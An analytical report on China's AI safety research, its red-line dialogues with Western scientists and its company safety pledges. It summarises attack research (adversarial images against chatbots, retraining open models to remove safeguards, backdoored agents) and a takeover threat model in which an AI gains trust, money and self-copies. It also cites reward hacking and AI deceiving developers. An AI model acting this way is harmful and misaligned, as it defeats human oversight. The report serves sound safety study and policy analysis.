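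The totals make this explanation quite plausible. The database held about 130 papers by the end of April 2024 and about 270 by mid-December, so the number of papers roughly doubled, as did the number of groups, from 11 to 24. If the December count of groups covered only the latest 12 months, the comparison would be fairer and the doubling more impressive, because 24 groups would have come from a little over 200 papers, compared with 11 from about 130. Without knowing which period Concordia AI used, one can't treat the increase in groups as evidence of a change separate from the growth in papers.

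*The State of AI Safety in China* also tries to judge quality. In eight of the 11 groups from May 2024, at least one anchor author had received or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or was among the most-cited 2 percent of scientists in their field. Concordia AI admits that these measures are incomplete and out of date. They show that established researchers had entered the field, but they reflect earlier work that may have had nothing to do with safety.

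### Growth after 2024

The number of technical safety papers published each month held steady through 2024 and then rose. At the start of 2025, Concordia AI thought the steady rate might mean interest had levelled off. It released a new edition of its main report on 14 July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI's latest figures are around 36 papers in June 2025, twice the monthly average for 2024, and 57 in April 2026, more than three times that average.

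These figures each cover a single month, and researchers tend to post papers in bunches around conference deadlines, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain. But the bunching would have to be very large to explain a threefold difference. In early 2025, Concordia AI expected research to speed up if AI agents, robots and AI for science attracted more attention. Agents were already popular in 2024, when 17 papers had "agent" in their titles.

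The number of key groups grew much more slowly, from 24 to 28. Established groups may have been publishing more, or much of the new work may have come from teams that had not yet reached three papers. Concordia AI may also have raised its threshold for key groups, as it had in May 2024.

### What the researchers studied

The most ambitious work of 2023 was *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which appeared on 30 October. Its team included Yang Yaodong, who runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University, and Gao Wen, a co-author of the 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence. As Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* explains, the survey divides alignment into two parts. "Forward alignment" means making a system aligned, for instance by training it on human feedback or preparing it for conditions that differ from its training. "Backward alignment" means checking and governing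 the system through assurance techniques and rules.

The survey gave Chinese researchers an overview of the field's technical methods and came with a website of tutorials, though it tested no models. Three of its co-authors worked for Concordia AI, including the chief executive, Brian Tse.

Other teams attacked existing models to find weaknesses. A group led by Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of the security company RealAI, made adversarial images, which are altered so that an AI system misreads them. The researchers could not see inside commercial chatbots, so they designed the images against models whose workings they could see, then tested them on the chatbots. The attacks succeeded 22 percent of the time against Google's Bard, 26 percent against Microsoft's Bing Chat, 45 percent against OpenAI's GPT-4V and 86 percent against Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The team also identified two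 of Bard's defences and found ways around them.

A team from Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara studied open models, which anybody can download and retrain. They got such a model to produce harmful content by retraining it on 100 malicious examples in English for one hour on a single graphics processor. The method worked on several Chinese and foreign model families. The retrained models mostly remained helpful at ordinary tasks, so a user might notice nothing wrong. This finding matters more for misuse than most of the others because a determined user may be able to undo a developer's safety training once the model is public.

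Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors in agents that shop online or use software tools, with substantial success. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a system misbehave.

Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. It has more than 200 questions on categories that include biological and chemical harms, cyberattacks, malware, the management of critical infrastructure and psychological manipulation. Much of this is recognisably frontier safety, and none of those categories depends on Chinese political taboos. But a benchmark of this type mostly measures whether a model will answer a dangerous question, not whether its answer would help anyone do harm. A weak model that gives a useless recipe therefore scores worse than a strong model that could give a working one but refuses.

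OpenEval, from the natural language processing laboratory at Tianjin University, relates more directly to the fear of losing control of AI. Its safety tests cover "power-seeking", "self-awareness", "reward myopia" (a preference for quick rewards over larger later ones) and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. The 2021 paper's argument for catastrophe lacked a step about power-seeking, and by the spring of 2024 the Tianjin laboratory was testing chatbots for it. It is debatable how much such tests reveal, since a chatbot that says it wants power may only be repeating science fiction from its training data, and one that says it doesn't may have learned that people prefer that answer.

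Fudan's language processing group was blunter in a survey of AI agents, warning that if agents became more intelligent than people and developed ambitions, they "could potentially attempt to seize control of the world". The warning appears in a section on security and trustworthiness, while most of the survey is about how agents work.

Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China published a preprint on controlling the misuse of AI in science, especially chemistry. The team built a benchmark for red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a system so that developers can fix weaknesses before others exploit them.

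Concordia AI's review of 2024 lists three papers on this theme among the year's notable work. They examined the risks of AI agents in science, tested the safety of language models in chemistry, and checked whether models behaved safely across a range of scientific tasks. All three were international collaborations, but they show Chinese scientists working on one of the dangers that most worry their Western colleagues.

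### The shortage of interpretability research

The 2021 paper had called for interpretable models, but interpretability papers made up only a small share of Concordia AI's database. Researchers at Peking University used a simple linear method to read a language model's representation of someone's beliefs from its internal activity. A team led by Ma Yi of the University of Hong Kong was trying to build a model similar to today's large ones, but with mathematics that people could fully interpret from the start.

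Part of the shortage arises because Concordia AI's database leaves out interpretability research on small models, which researchers often study because they are easier to analyse. The number and share of interpretability papers both rose in 2024. Several teams looked for the neurons, layers or attention heads (components that decide which parts of a text the model draws on) responsible for safe behaviour. If developers knew which parts produced a model's refusals, they could monitor them or protect them from the sort of retraining that defeated the open models' safeguards.

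### Who did the work, and who paid

Universities account for 20 of the 28 key groups in the latest count, and the groups in the 2024 list were mostly in Beijing and Shanghai. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes Tsinghua as a top producer of safety-related research. The largest contributor outside the universities is Shanghai AI Lab, which co-authored roughly one paper in ten, according to EconoTimes. The lab's main aims, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, are to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs; safety is not its stated focus.

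Companies contributed less. The number of private company laboratories among the key groups rose from two in May 2024 to five in December. Even the May figure overstates Chinese industry's contribution, because ByteDance's researchers had done their qualifying work in the United States, and Microsoft Research Asia, also on the May list, belongs to an American company. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. This is a rough estimate from people who run a Chinese AI safety community and are looking for donations.

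Paper counts do not measure how much money the field receives. The state has paid for some of the research, including the 2021 paper, and it backs Shanghai AI Lab, but the total funding for alignment or safety cannot be worked out from these facts.

Private giving is no easier to trace. Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received an estimated 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has published how much of that, if any, reached AI safety. Foreign non-profits that want to fund work in China must either register an office there or pay for temporary projects through a Chinese partner's bank account. Nick Corvino argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that these arrangements favour established institutions and leave independent safety researchers with "basically no money".

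## Dialogues with foreign scientists and the push for a Chinese safety institute

Between October 2023 and September 2024, 18 people who worked in China signed one or more of four joint texts with foreign scientists about extreme risks from AI. They asked governments to register powerful models, rule out certain abilities and spend far more on safety research. Several of them later promoted a Chinese counterpart to the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and they launched one in February 2025.

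These exchanges were a small part of the contact between China and the West on AI. By May 2024, Concordia AI had counted eight AI-focused dialogues between the two sides since 2022, only two of them mainly about frontier safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) mentions long-standing discussions on a different subject, AI and national security, between American think tanks and a Tsinghua University centre led by Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

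### The two texts of October 2023

The paper on extreme risks that *Science* published in May 2024 first appeared in October 2023 as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). Four of its 24 authors worked in China: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law.

The group described two ways in which people could lose control of AI. In the first, a system with goals that nobody intended might win people's trust, acquire money and influence, and copy itself across the world's servers so that nobody could stop it. In the second, which requires no scheming by the AI, companies, governments and armies could hand over one decision after another because AI was faster and cheaper, and anyone who still paid people to check its work would fall behind. A country that slowed down alone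 would also fall behind, which helps explain why the group wanted international rules as well as national ones.

Bengio and colleagues asked governments to register frontier systems during development, monitor the use of supercomputers, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities before release. They also wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Until such laws existed, they asked companies to publish "if-then commitments" stating which precautions they would take if a model showed a particular dangerous ability. The strictest scrutiny would apply only to a few models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers.

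Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in the same month at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the resulting statement in English and Chinese. Four of the 19 signatories worked in China: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI.

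They wanted independent audits of frontier developers and compulsory registration for anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain capability level, including copies and derivatives of open-source models. They also proposed "red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. It is hard to see how this could work for an open model, because its developer doesn't know who has downloaded it and can't switch off their copies.

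The Chinese text is a little stricter than the English. In English, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system will not cross the red lines. In Chinese, they must prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which comes close to a licence. Neither version specifies the red lines.

### The five red lines

The signatories answered that question in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at a meeting that BAAI co-hosted. This time 13 of the 25 signatories worked in China, according to the list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. They included Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun and several people from business, among them the chief executive of Zhipu AI, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines, which the signatories described as a list to build on:

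| Red line | What no AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create a new system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance |
| Power-seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
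| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other lines |

The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system can do, while the rule on power-seeking covers what it does. A model able to steal from a bank by hacking its computers would break the cyberattack rule even if it had never tried, and a regulator could in principle test for that ability before release. Power-seeking is harder to test for because almost any useful AI agent gains some access or information while doing a job, and the signatories did not define how much would be "undue". The words "substantially" and "serious" are similarly open to interpretation.

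The ban on deception protects the other four because testers judge a model by its behaviour in tests. If a model could reliably hide an ability from them, they could not tell whether it had crossed any of the lines.

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would stay within the limits. Each country would register models and training runs above certain thresholds. International auditors would check each country's regulations against a global standard, and a country that fell short would lose access to global markets. Fu, a former senior Chinese diplomat, thus endorsed international audits of China's rules, though her signature did not bind the government.

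According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the red lines on the second day to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee. The organisers say that officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the statement. This is weak evidence of support, because the organisers had an interest in reporting a success and officials can express enthusiasm at a private meeting without committing to anything. The meeting does show that the scientists could put the proposal directly to people in power.

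### Venice and after

In September 2024, 33 people, 12 of whom worked in China, signed a third statement in Venice. The new Chinese signatories included Zhipu AI's chief scientist, Tang Jie, and two researchers from Shanghai AI Lab. The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is mostly about how governments could find out in time whether AI was doing the things the Beijing statement had said it must never do, and how they could trust one another's findings.

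The signatories wanted each state to have an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together, and they would draw up a global contingency plan.

They also proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing would be enough below the threshold, but above it a developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design was safe. States could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or release. But the signatories said that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. If governments had applied this rule strictly, it could have worked as a ban on models above the threshold until that science was developed.

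Finally, they called for global funds for research on verification, meaning ways for a state to check what developers, and eventually other states, say about their AI systems. Possible methods included independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Rival governments would have little reason to accept limits on AI unless they could check that the other side was keeping to them.

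Later meetings dealt with more immediate dangers. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants discussed evidence that some existing systems could deceive their developers and undermine attempts to control them. They again took their statement to senior Chinese officials. In 2026, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a declaration in London about cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration's main warning that, within a year, people with minimal technical skill and no state backing would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed.

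### A third or a tenth for safety?

Both October 2023 texts and the Beijing statement include a demand that AI developers and public funders devote at least a third of their research and development budgets to safety. In the October paper, the third also covers "ethical use", so work on algorithmic discrimination could count towards it. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

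Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang and Kai-Fu Lee personally backed about 10 to 20 percent, although both Zhangs signed texts with a higher figure.

The proposed shares imply very different budgets. A laboratory that spends a third of its budget on safety has two yuan left for everything else for each yuan of safety research, compared with four at 20 percent and nine at 10 percent. The shares also apply to different things, since Zhang Ya-Qin spoke of capital and Lee of staff, while the joint texts concern research budgets. The two Zhangs may have signed the higher figure as a compromise with their colleagues, or given a lower one at home because it sounded more achievable. Either way, their signatures on the joint texts suggest that they wanted much more safety spending, but are weaker evidence that they had settled on a third.

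The Venice statement sets no such figure for laboratories. Its signatories asked only that the new research funds grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

### How foreign meetings helped at home

Singer and colleagues argue that meetings like these helped make frontier safety a legitimate policy subject in China, because prominent Chinese scientists took part in them and joined foreign statements. They draw on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. Chinese scientists also attended the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. The institutes gave Chinese experts something specific to ask for, and a small, well-connected group then adapted the idea to Chinese politics.

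Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng were especially important. They could tell Chinese officials what foreigners were doing and tell foreigners what Beijing might accept. Xi Jinping has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Xue advises the State Council and runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Fu brought diplomatic experience, and Zeng has sat on both a Chinese government committee on AI governance and a United Nations advisory body.

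Yao, at least, also warned Chinese audiences. At WAIC in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

The order of events fits this explanation but does not prove that the foreign meetings were necessary. In 2021, Xue's committee had already called for permanent human control of AI, and Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun had published their paper on artificial general intelligence. The meetings probably did more to raise the standing of these ideas than to supply them. Foreign influence is much clearer in the case of the institute. Singer and colleagues found no sign before June 2024 that China would create one, seven months after the British and American announcements.

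### The contest to be China's institute

At the BAAI conference that month, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised the subject during a panel on AI safety, and several Chinese panellists responded warmly to the idea of a Chinese safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month.

In July, several Chinese institutions published a working report called *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, with Xue as lead drafter. In economics, a public good is something people can benefit from whether or not they helped pay for it, such as clean air. Public goods tend to be underfunded because everyone can wait for someone else to pay. Research on preventing an AI catastrophe fits the description fairly well, since a method that one country publishes can protect all the others. The idea gives governments a reason to fund such research and share the results,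 even while their companies compete.

Chinese and international texts both described AI safety as a global public good. The Oxford signatories called it "a global public good" in October 2023, Xue and his colleagues put the idea in their paper's title nine months later, and the Venice signatories used the phrase as their headline in September 2024. The Venice signatories also urged states to give AI safety institutes enough resources. Xue, Yao, Fu and Zeng all signed the Venice statement, although China did not yet have such an institute.

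In July 2024, the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety. This encouraged speculation that China would create a safety institute, and several groups tried to claim the role. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) dates the launch of a Shanghai body to July 2024 and the launch of the similarly named Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance to September. Zeng leads the Beijing institute, which serves the city and appears to test Chinese models for safety. Also in September, he showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a national institute. Websites purporting to represent a national institute also appeared.

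Foreign governments had no obvious Chinese partner to work with. In October, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommended five existing organisations for different purposes, such as CAICT for testing models and TC260 for standards. The following month, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work with ten members, without China. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the first meeting in San Francisco as individuals. DigiChina reports competing guesses about why China was absent: its bureaucracy had moved too slowly, the organisers wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials feared founding an institute and then not being invited.

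The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Six of its eight member organisations are universities or research institutes: Tsinghua, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two are CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both part of the industry ministry. The latter has little connection with AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development.

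Neither the Beijing institute nor the Shanghai body is a member of CnAISDA. Zeng still has ties to it, since he is one of its listed experts and works at the Institute of Automation. Its Chinese name is also the one on his slide. By forming a coalition, the government avoided having to choose one of the larger institutions over the others.

### What CnAISDA does

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", while the English name reverses the order, perhaps to suit each audience. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

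The text that CnAISDA presented in Paris draws heavily on the IDAIS statements. The Venice statement said early international steps had shown that cooperation was possible "despite geopolitical tensions", and the Paris text opens with much the same point in the same words. Its references to scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and to early-warning thresholds also come from the Venice statement. A passage about curbing the spread and operation of dangerous models resembles one in the Beijing statement. Yao and Xue had signed both statements and spoke at the launch, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence.

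However, the six proposals in the Paris text leave out most of the obligations, including compulsory registration, safety cases, independent audits and loss of market access. CnAISDA "encourages" countries to invest more in safety but does not ask for a third of research budgets. The Chinese version is even milder on one point. In English the aim is to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but in Chinese it is only to give early warning of such systems.

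In a newspaper article about the launch, Fu, CnAISDA's best-known advocate, defended open-source models against warnings from Bengio, one of the founders of IDAIS. She accepted that such models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Her position suits a country whose leading developers release many of their models openly, but it is hard to reconcile with the Oxford demand that operators be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous system.

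CnAISDA has no evident power to regulate companies, and it was not set up to test models itself. As of October 2025, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The British institute, by comparison, had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's legal relationship with the government was unclear, although an official of the National Development and Reform Commission had publicly confirmed that the government supported it.

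CnAISDA's members test models under their own names. CAICT, for instance, invited companies to register for its own assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If CnAISDA disappeared, this work could presumably continue, but China would lose a recognised point of contact for foreign institutes, and the experts involved would lose a platform that strengthens their position at home.

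Contact with the United States became harder almost immediately. In March 2025 the American government put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's founding members, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing gives American researchers a reason to be cautious about working with BAAI, although it does not forbid conversation.

CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute, was still active in July 2026, nearly a year and a half after its launch, when it organised a closed-door evening discussion at WAIC on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over systems that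 work on long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He and other speakers presented methods for measuring safety from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, which are members of CnAISDA, rather than work by CnAISDA itself. CnAISDA promised to continue research on evaluating frontier models, and the participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should have.

Two days before that event, China had founded a much larger body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding member countries (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). A commentator in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that the planned organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. But CnAISDA was still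 presenting itself as China's representative to foreign safety institutes the week the organisation was founded. The two could coexist, since CnAISDA is a network of Chinese research institutions such as universities and laboratories, while the new organisation's members are governments, which allows it to negotiate agreements between states as CnAISDA cannot.

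## What companies said about frontier risk, and what they did

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a joint safety pledge. A year earlier, Chinese AI companies had said very little in public about extreme risks. Their testing and disclosure changed more slowly than their public statements. The pledge did not commit any of them to hold back a model that was too dangerous.

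### From ethics principles to extreme risks

Chinese companies had some experience making promises about AI before 2023. In May 2019 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), whose members include the country's top technology firms and universities, released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline. The translators' introduction to New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019) describes the pledge as "relatively general". The pledge included the phrase "secure/safe and controllable", similar to wording China's leaders used.

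Robin Li of Baidu warned about losing control of advanced AI in May 2023, but Concordia AI knew of no major report by a Chinese developer on frontier risks before that December. People who tested Chinese models in 2023 mostly looked for toxic or biased answers and content the state forbids.

Alibaba and Tencent published reports in December 2023 and January 2024, which *The State of AI Safety in China* summarises. Alibaba discussed robustness, ways of giving models human values, and watermarks for AI-made material. Tencent devoted a chapter to aligning large models with human values. It noted that OpenAI had set aside resources for "superalignment", or aligning systems more capable than people, and for research on how people can supervise work they cannot easily check.

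In April 2024, Baidu's safety/security team wrote about red-teaming, which it presented mainly as a way to meet Chinese content rules. The team also described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for biological misuse, so it knew about such tests, whether or not it ran any.

The heads of four start-ups discussed safety at the BAAI conference in June 2024 and, according to Concordia AI, raised quite different concerns. Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Moonshot AI's chief executive raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". Zhang Peng of Zhipu said his company had signed an international safety pledge a few weeks earlier. ModelBest's chief executive was more concerned with what happens when companies put models into robots and make them available to ordinary users.

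Only the first two were clearly talking about the dangers that worried Yao and Bengio. Someone who compares their future product to a nuclear bomb is also telling investors how powerful it might become, so the remark is not purely evidence of fear. Strong language did not go together with formal promises. Baichuan, Moonshot and ModelBest were not among the original signatories of the international pledge or the first 17 companies to sign the Chinese one.

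### What developers disclosed about their models

By May 2024, Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu and DeepSeek had each described its safety work on a recent model or model family. Concordia AI read the three descriptions and found no testing for frontier risks in any of them.

Shanghai AI Lab said it trained its InternLM2 model with a new form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to earn high predicted ratings. The first model may find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The lab claimed to have reduced this problem but did not explain how it measured the reduction. It tested InternLM2 mainly for performance and reported no results on safety benchmarks.

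Zhipu's paper on its ChatGLM models described similar training, mostly intended to make the models do what users asked. The company defined safety as avoiding harmful or toxic content and anything likely to provoke controversy. This definition would presumably cover instructions for making a poison, but not a model's ability to deceive its testers. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said he was working on superalignment, but the company had not yet published any research on it.

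In its technical paper on DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek called alignment with human values its ultimate objective, but it described few concrete safety measures and reported no safety benchmark. Singer recounts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that users could easily bypass the safeguards of a DeepSeek model that predated the company's January 2025 release, and that one user reportedly obtained a recipe for methamphetamine.

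These papers don't prove that no company tested its models for dangerous abilities, since companies can keep the results private. Concordia AI described companies' internal ethics and governance work as largely "a black box". But a developer with good results would have had an obvious reason to publish them, especially once the subject became popular.

Ant Group's claim about its staff is equally hard to check. In December 2023 Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president, said that nearly 20 percent of the technical team for large models worked on ethics, close to the one-fifth that Kai-Fu Lee had proposed for safety a month earlier. The claim has some support, because Ant did have people doing serious work in the area. Its employees were the only lead authors on an international standard for testing the security of language models, released in April 2024.

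The main uncertainty is what Ant meant by "ethics". At a conference in 2024, another Ant executive proposed a "traffic light" system that would show a red light to AI applications that violate human values, which suggests that the company used such terms broadly. The later estimate that each main Chinese AI company had five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction also suggests a broad meaning. If Ant were typical and "ethics" meant only that work, a 20 percent share would imply a team of only 25 to 50 people. It seems more likely that Ant also counted people who filtered content, protected data or handled compliance.

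### The Seoul and AIIA pledges

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at an international AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government (2024) highlighted Zhipu's participation because a pledge without any Chinese developer would have left out one of the two leading countries in AI. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

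In December, AIIA announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which CAICT had drafted. Zhipu signed again, and 16 other Chinese companies joined it, including the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI, ByteDance's cloud business, and the state-owned operator China Mobile. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the promises are similar and the wording is sometimes identical. The two texts also have large differences, as the full English versions in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) show.

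| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | AI models generally, with extra tests for large models |
| Testing | Red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", inside and outside the company; risk assessment before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Red-teaming before every release or update; priority for reasoning, decision-making and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law |
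| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable; do not develop or deploy a model if the risk cannot be kept below that level | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by the next summit; share sensitive details with governments or other trusted bodies | Disclose safety measures, abilities, limitations and risks; no deadline |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; no penalties | Voluntary; "oversight of all stakeholders", but no penalties |

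The rule on thresholds is the most demanding part of the Seoul text. A company must decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable, explain its choice with specific examples, monitor how close its models are to that level, and say what it will do if a model reaches it. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

A "baseline" in the Chinese pledge could serve the same purpose, but the pledge doesn't require baselines to concern severe harm or specify what happens when a model falls short. A company could set a maximum rate of offensive answers and reasonably claim to have kept its promise. Zhang Peng personally signed the IDAIS scientists' five red lines in March 2024, but none of them appears in the pledge his company signed in December.

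On testing, the AIIA text is firmer than the Seoul text in one way, since it expressly covers updates as well as new models. However, its list of priority fields suggests a focus on whether customers such as hospitals and banks can rely on a model. Neither text mentions biological weapons or cyberattacks by name, but a company that tests only whether its model gives sound legal advice has plainly not met the Seoul text.

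Unlike the Seoul signatories, the Chinese companies also promised to watch for data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data), encrypt operational data and take "appropriate safety measures" when releasing open-source models. The last promise matters because so many Chinese models are open, but each company can decide what is appropriate. Loss of control appears only in the sixth commitment, where companies promise to research "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, alongside bias and discrimination.

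Neither pledge has an enforcement mechanism. The Seoul signatories committed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, so anyone could check whether they had done so. The AIIA pledge has no such deadline. But the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides AIIA and oversees CAICT, so a Chinese company may find the AIIA pledge harder to ignore than its wording suggests. Singer points out that recommendations by AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 became a foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

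That history could also explain some of the vagueness. If a company expects a voluntary promise to become law, it has good reason not to promise to stop development. Singer suggests that the red lines are missing because Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, was trying to show that it would not overregulate. Both explanations are plausible, and they support each other, because a ministry that wants growth is unlikely to press companies for stricter promises than they want to make.

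### What the signatories delivered

AIIA published the first results on 18 July 2025. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that 18 companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, out of the 22 that had signed by then, disclosed a total of 43 "typical practices". According to CAICT's blue book on AI safety governance (2026), these included the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

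This was progress on transparency from companies that had disclosed very little. But the 18 companies disclosed only 43 practices, about 2.4 each, for a pledge with six commitments. One practice can serve more than one commitment, so the average doesn't prove that companies neglected any of them, but it suggests that they chose examples rather than giving a full account. CAICT's blue book also treats checking the disclosures' accuracy as a task for the future.

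Elsewhere, the blue book gives examples of what Chinese companies were doing. Tencent built a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in AI software, iFlytek searched its code for flaws that attackers could exploit, and China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risk. On the limits that a company should set in advance, the blue book cites Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, but its example for frontier risks is OpenAI. For tests of whether models deceive their developers, it cites Anthropic, OpenAI and other foreign groups. CAICT had good reason to display Chinese work on these dangers, and it thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for helping with the report, so the lack of a Chinese example suggests that there was little such work to cite.

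The record on the Seoul commitments is less clear. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from October 2025, states that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them and that compliance was patchy worldwide. A month later, Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, as having published a safety framework and as still implementing it. Zhipu may have published the framework in between, or the two assessments may have applied different standards. Even by the later assessment, Zhipu had not finished implementing its framework nine months after the Paris deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments.

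CAICT and other members of CnAISDA presented a revised Chinese pledge at WAIC on 26 July 2025. Secrss (2025) has the text in both languages. The revised pledge adds a commitment on international cooperation. Signatories would also assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and prevent such abuse in "high-risk scenarios". This is closer to the misuse that Western developers test for, although the text does not name biological weapons or any other specific danger.

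However, the revision also removed the earlier wording about "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the text's only direct reference to AI that people cannot control. Its sponsors had presented the revision as stronger on frontier risk. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter clause, and they kept the promise of risk management throughout development. DeepSeek, then the Chinese AI company best known abroad, was absent from this second round.

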